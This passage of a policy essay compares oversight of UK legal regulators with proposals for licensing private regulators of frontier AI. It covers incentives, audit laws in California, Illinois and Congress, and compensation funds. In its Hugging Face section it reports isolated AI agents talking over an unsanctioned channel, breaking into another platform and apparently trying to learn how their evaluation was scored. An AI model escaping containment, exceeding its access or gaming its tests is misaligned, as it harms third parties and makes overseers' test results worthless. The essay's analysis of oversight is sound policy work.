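The SRA covers most of the regulated market. If its authority ended without a replacement, more than 10,000 firms would lose the right to conduct litigation or do other reserved work. No other regulator is nearly large enough to take them on. Cancellation would also formally apply to the Law Society, which is the approved regulator but must let the SRA run itself.

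Intervention is more believable. The LSB could take over the SRA's functions or nominate someone else to do so, perhaps keeping most of the staff and systems. But the LSB is small, and Lloyd thought it needed more expertise in supervision even for its current job, so it would probably have to find an outsider to run the SRA.

The LSB has no power to decide who sits on a regulator's board, as it noted in September 2026 when it said it was disappointed by the leadership and accountability that the SRA's board had shown. Most owners of a failing organisation would try replacing the board first, since that is milder than taking over its work. The LSB can set targets for the board, criticise it or fine the regulator, but a takeover is the only way it can remove the board from control.

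A new scheme could easily avoid some of these problems. A government licensing private AI regulators could reserve the right to remove their directors and refuse to let any of them become as dominant as the SRA. If three regulators each oversaw two frontier developers, revoking one licence would leave two developers needing a new regulator, a much smaller problem than finding one for 10,000 law firms.

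Revoking a regulator's licence could still be awkward. The two developers it oversaw might have models in use by hundreds of millions of people. The government would have to take those models offline or let them run for a while without a regulator, and it would be under great pressure to let them run. The surviving regulators would also need more specialists quickly, and the obvious candidates would be the failed regulator's former staff. The threat of revocation is therefore weaker when other regulators have little spare capacity.

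### Overseeing the regulators of frontier AI

Hadfield and Clark concede that a government needs expertise of its own to oversee private regulators, though they doubt that it can invent the tests itself. These positions are compatible because judging a test can be easier than inventing one. But a new test for whether a model will help someone make a toxin may be hard for anyone to judge except its inventors and the developers whose models are tested. The LSB struggled to assess the SRA's work even in legal services, where the main questions were whether client money was missing and whether anyone had checked.

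Information is likely to be a bigger problem than expertise. At SSB, the SRA relied too much on what the firm told it, and the LSB in turn relied on what the SRA reported. In a regulatory market, the developer similarly informs the private regulator, which informs the government. If the developer leaves something out, the private regulator's report can omit it too, without anyone having lied to the government.

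A dispute at OpenAI shows how delicate the first link can be. In October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The Associated Press gave both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

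Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company is entitled to protect sensitive information, and its staff can mishandle it even with good motives. On either account, though, OpenAI decided what its employees could tell an outside evaluator and what would happen if they overstepped. A licensed private regulator would depend on similar conversations, though METR is not one. A licence that gave the regulator a legal right to information and protected employees who supplied it would help. The government would also want a way to hear from those employees directly, in case the regulator chose not to pass on bad news about a client.

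Better pay for regulators might also help. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies incentives in a regulatory market for AI using evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually adopt whatever strategies earn the most. In the model, companies can behave safely or recklessly, private regulators decide whether to invest in better ways of catching recklessness, and the government chooses how to reward the regulators.

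Paying regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, which the paper calls a bounty incentive, works badly because companies adjust their behaviour to how closely their regulator is watching. A vigilant regulator deters its clients from unsafe behaviour, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and has little reason to stay vigilant. Once it relaxes, its clients again benefit from being reckless.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han recommend "vigilant incentives" instead, under which the government rewards a regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. A good regulator then gets paid even when its clients behave well, and has a reason to invest in better methods.

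This result is theoretical, so it doesn't show how large the reward should be. It also assumes that the government will discover enough of what its regulators miss, which the LSB found hardest. The SRA's failures came to light because law firms collapsed and clients lost money, and the LSB then took months or years to establish what had gone wrong. A government using vigilant incentives would need to look for missed failures before they caused harm, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated a random sample of the auditors' pollution readings. For frontier AI, the government would need to test some of the models itself.

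Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission can therefore fine the company whose conduct it wants to change, whereas the LSB fines the regulator.

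Direct supervision also removes the intermediary between the overseer and the company. In May 2026 the LSB feared that more law firms would fail, but it could only ask the SRA how it was responding. The Commission can approach a developer directly. According to The Next Web, it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they contain and test their models, after AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

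It is too early to say whether the Commission will do better than the LSB. Its powers are four months old, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing outside those powers. The Commission also has to find its own technical expertise and still depends on companies for much of what it knows.

A government could combine the two approaches by licensing private regulators while keeping the power to inspect developers itself. It could then check a regulator's findings without waiting for a disaster. It could also supervise a developer temporarily if the developer's regulator lost its licence, which would make revocation a more credible threat. But the government would have to pay for a capable public inspectorate, and much of the appeal of a regulatory market is that private firms would bear that cost.

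## Measuring success and making good the harm

Government inspectors need a standard to check private regulators against. Before writing one, a government has to decide which activities need a licence, what counts as success, and who bears the loss when regulation fails. The Legal Services Act is fairly precise about which activities need a licence and has a working system for allocating losses, but it is vague about what counts as success.

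Carrying on a reserved legal activity without being entitled to is a crime under the Legal Services Act 2007, punishable by up to two years in prison. People who did not know they were breaking the rule, and could not reasonably have known, have a defence. The offence doesn't depend on harm to a client, so a person who conducts litigation without authorisation is guilty even if the client wins.

### The regulatory objectives

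The Act gives the Legal Services Board (LSB) and the approved regulators nine objectives to promote. Parliament added the last of them in 2023.

- the public interest
- the constitutional principle of the rule of law
- access to justice
- the interests of consumers
- competition between providers of legal services
- an independent, strong, diverse and effective legal profession
- public understanding of citizens' legal rights and duties
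- lawyers' adherence to professional principles, such as integrity and confidentiality
- the prevention and detection of economic crime

The Act does not rank its regulatory objectives, and they can conflict. In 2014, for example, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) proposed lowering the minimum insurance cover for firms to £500,000. This could have reduced small firms' costs and perhaps their prices, which would have helped competition and access to justice. But a client who lost £1 million through a solicitor's mistake would have had guaranteed cover for only half of it. The Legal Services Board (LSB) refused the proposal, but it could have cited the objectives to support either decision.

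In the regulatory markets model, a government ideally sets outcomes it can measure. Hadfield suggests requiring self-driving cars to have fewer accidents than human drivers, or chatbots to make things up less often than a set rate. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that already works this way. It requires a generative AI model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

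Two inspectors who ran the Chinese test would probably get similar results, but they might not if they had to assess "the rule of law". Even a precise test can measure the wrong thing, though. A model might refuse the questions in the test bank but answer a dangerous one that is worded differently.

### How clients get their money back

Clients of a failed or careless law firm can seek redress in several ways. The Legal Ombudsman handles complaints about poor service and can order a lawyer to pay compensation. Firms must also carry insurance, which pays for mistakes such as missing a court deadline. If a solicitor steals a client's money, the client can apply to the SRA's compensation fund.

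The fund expects to pay £30 million over the collapse of PM Law, according to Legal Futures' *Revealed* (2026). By April, two months after the group closed, clients had received about £16 million. The fund had paid £9.3 million of this, and the rest came from money left in the firm's client account.

Other solicitors cover the fund's losses. For 2026–27 the SRA wants to raise £46.3 million, 78% more than the year before. If the LSB approves, about 190,000 solicitors would each contribute £170, up from £70, and each firm's contribution would rise from £1,950 to £2,170. The arrangement is good for clients, but it puts little financial pressure on the SRA, because the solicitors and firms that pay for a failure of supervision can't easily switch to another regulator.

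The SRA forecasts the fund's costs from six years of past claims, leaving out "exceptionally large" cases such as Axiom Ince. It told the LSB that PM Law's collapse would not change this policy. Axiom Ince is due to cost the fund £39 million, and the two collapses together will cost about one and a half times what the SRA hopes to raise next year. The policy is defensible for law firms, since the fund keeps reserves for such events and the SRA may recover some of the Axiom Ince money. A fund for AI accidents could not leave the largest losses out of its forecasts, because covering them would be its main purpose.

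### What "high confidence" means

In Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example for frontier AI, an expert group would vet and license red-teaming companies to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. The group would license a company if the company's work "warrants high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable to state-of-the-art attempts to make it help non-state actors produce listed toxins.

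This standard applies to the testing company and only indirectly to the model. The experts assess whether the company's methods would justify confidence in the models it passes. They would give applicants early guidance, decide on the first group of applications, and then re-examine the licensed companies, perhaps often at first.

Hadfield and Clark leave it to the experts to define the main terms. The table lists what the experts would have to decide for each one.

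| Term | What the experts would have to decide |
|---|---|
| "High confidence" | How sure is sure enough, and what evidence would justify it |
| "Not vulnerable" | Whether one successful attack fails a model, and how much help counts as success |
| "State-of-the-art" | Which methods of attack a tester must try, and how soon it must adopt new ones |
| "Baseline capabilities" | What the same people could do without the model |

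Some of these decisions are technical, but the first is largely political. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help an attacker, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that risk the public should accept. Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to make such choices. Unless the government set the acceptable level of risk itself, it would be leaving this one to a committee.

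The experts would also have little settled science to draw on. Hadfield calls current red-teaming methods "largely ad hoc", and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it is to build evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend. Professional judgement may still be the best starting point. But until the experts set more specific requirements, two companies could hold the same licence while one tests much less rigorously than the other. Developers could then choose the more lenient company, which the licence is supposed to prevent.

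### Why rare disasters can't rank regulators

A government could try to avoid these judgements by looking at results and removing the licence of any regulator whose clients cause a disaster. This works badly when disasters are rare.

Suppose that each of six frontier developers has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year. Together they would cause 0.06 disasters a year on average, or one about every 17 years. Now suppose that one regulator oversees two of these developers, while a more lenient rival oversees two others whose yearly risk is 2% each. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through ten years without a disaster is:

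- 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, for the stricter regulator's clients
- 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, for the lenient regulator's clients

The lenient regulator's clients are twice as dangerous, but it would probably still go a decade without a disaster among them. The stricter regulator would have an 18% chance of a disaster among its clients in that time, and might lose its licence as a result.

Lawyers, by contrast, draw thousands of complaints each year. If one regulator's firms attracted twice as many complaints per client as another's, the LSB could see the difference within months. Complaints are an imperfect guide because they mostly reflect everyday service, and a firm can keep its clients happy while someone steals from the client account. But they still give an overseer far more information than a record of zero disasters.

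Defenders of licensing can reply that the government should count test failures and near misses instead. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, already defines a "critical safety incident" to include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model (Office of Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Neither has to hurt anyone to count. If each of the six developers had one such incident every two years, the government would have 30 to study after a decade, but would probably have seen no disasters.

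Counting near misses would be an improvement, but nobody knows how well they predict disasters, and finding out would require data from many disasters. A regulator that searches hard for incidents and reports them all will look worse than one that does neither, so the government would need its own checks before using the counts to rank regulators.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning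 how the evaluation was scored.

That motive is a problem for anyone who wants to use test results in place of data on disasters, because a test is less informative if the system taking it is trying to find out how to score well, particularly if it succeeds.

The harm also came before OpenAI had sold anything, so a licence required only for releasing a model would have come too late. The Legal Services Act avoids a similar gap by requiring solicitors to be authorised before they take on any reserved work. An AI licence could be required before a developer trains a model above a certain size or lets agents use tools that might reach the internet.

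Hadfield and Clark's scheme does better than a release licence here because it requires frontier developers to have a regulator by a fixed date, so OpenAI would have had one in July. But a company licensed to test whether models help people make toxins would have had no particular reason to check whether agents could escape a cybersecurity test. The government would have to set outcomes for several kinds of harm, including harm from the developer's own experiments.

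It would also have to regulate red-teaming companies' experiments. These companies run powerful models in conditions meant to bring out dangerous behaviour, so a careless company could cause the next break-in.

The investigation was also expensive. A news item on the California State Senate's website, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, put METR's use of OpenAI's models at about $400,000. OpenAI provided this access for free, and the model METR used was from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. That doesn't discredit METR's findings, but a regulator that needs its client's goodwill to investigate it is in a weak position. A licence could require developers to provide this access.

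### California's voluntary scheme

California has come closest to putting part of the regulatory markets idea into law. Its bill, SB 813, changed a good deal during the legislative process.

In the 2025 version of the bill, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have had an affirmative defence (a legal argument that can defeat a claim) against certain civil lawsuits. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". The bill stalled that year, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, the non-profit behind it, planned to change the legal protection. By July 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission that would write both minimum and advanced safety standards.

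Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026, without the shield or the commission. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), which assess the risks of AI systems. An applicant must show that it is competent and explain which tests and metrics it proposes to use. The agency must also decide how to suspend or remove an IVO, for example over conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity.

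Developers do not have to hire an IVO. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit that followed the recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so it gives the developer some evidence of good conduct but does not make it immune.

An IVO may charge the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rule would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, where pollution auditors gave favourable readings even without a bonus because they wanted the factories to hire them again.

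A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors. It bars anyone not on the register from offering or carrying out an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. California requires auditors to register but does not require developers to be audited. The Legal Services Act, by contrast, imposes its requirements on lawyers, whose work can harm the public directly.

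SB 813 also sets no safety level that models must reach. Each IVO proposes its own metrics, and the agency judges whether the IVO is competent to use them. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government would set the outcome first.

*SB 813* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, collects the arguments of supporters and critics, who mostly commented on the earlier version with the commission. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI, and that the bill would help create them. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about every field that uses AI. Lawmakers largely met that objection by dropping the commission and requiring working groups of engineers and safety experts. TechNet, a technology trade association, objected that developers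 would face conflicting standards in different states, and the final law does less to address this.

In November, Newsom published a plan for carrying out the state's new AI laws. Fathom (2026) welcomed the plan, saying it reflected many of Fathom's recommendations. The main deadline is more than a year away, so it is too early to tell whether developers will volunteer for audits.

### Compulsory audits

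By contrast, a new Illinois law, SB 315, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. The developer must publish a summary of the findings. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, under which a federal centre would license IVOs. Large frontier developers would have to hire an IVO to audit them twice a year and give it unredacted records. The centre could revoke an IVO's licence and refer problems to the attorney general. The two representatives then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would also require independent audits of the largest developers.

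| Scheme | Must the regulated firm take part? | Who vets the regulator or auditor? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Services Act | Yes, for reserved activities | The LSB | In force |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | A state agency | Signed; IVO criteria due by 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | The law sets standards for the audit | Signed |
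| Virginia HB 797 | Not yet decided | A state commission is studying licensing | Study enacted; a bill may follow in 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | A federal centre | Draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act bill |

The Great American AI Act draft is the closest of the American proposals to a regulatory market, because it would require customers to buy from licensed suppliers. But its IVOs would mainly check whether developers follow the Act and whether their safety plans are adequate. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, a private regulator would write its own requirements and could penalise a developer for breaking them.

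Some critics doubt that private assessors are needed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out, in comments on another frontier AI framework, that there are only about five frontier labs. A government could perhaps assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. The argument is strong if the government can hire the experts, which Hadfield and Clark doubt.

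Anthropic, the company Clark co-founded, also wants compulsory independent evaluation. Its June 2026 proposal suggests government or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. Such funding would address the Gujarat problem more directly than SB 813 does, but it would also weaken the market, because evaluators would gain less from winning a developer's business.

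### Who would pay for an AI disaster

A solicitor in good standing with the SRA can still be sued for negligence. SB 813 follows the same principle, whereas the 2025 shield could have left some victims of a certified developer with nobody to claim from. That would have been hard to justify without a compensation fund or compulsory insurance to pay victims in the developer's place. The final law creates neither, and Hadfield and Clark's biological weapons example doesn't include them either.

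For now, much depends on the courts. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported that month. A lawsuit may eventually produce compensation or better safeguards, but it can take years, and any compensation is limited to what the company can pay.

The SRA's fund would be difficult to copy for AI. The SRA can spread a £30 million loss over almost 200,000 contributors, so each pays a modest amount. If six AI developers shared a £60 billion loss equally, each would owe £10 billion, and the one that caused it might already be insolvent. Insurers could take some of the risk, but there are too few past disasters to learn from, so they would struggle to price it, just as a government would struggle to rank the regulators. The state would probably have to pay for the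 largest losses.

Money can also repair much more of the harm in legal services. A client who gets a stolen house deposit back has suffered months of worry but can still buy a house. After a biological attack, compensation could pay for treatment and support bereaved families, but most of the loss would be permanent.
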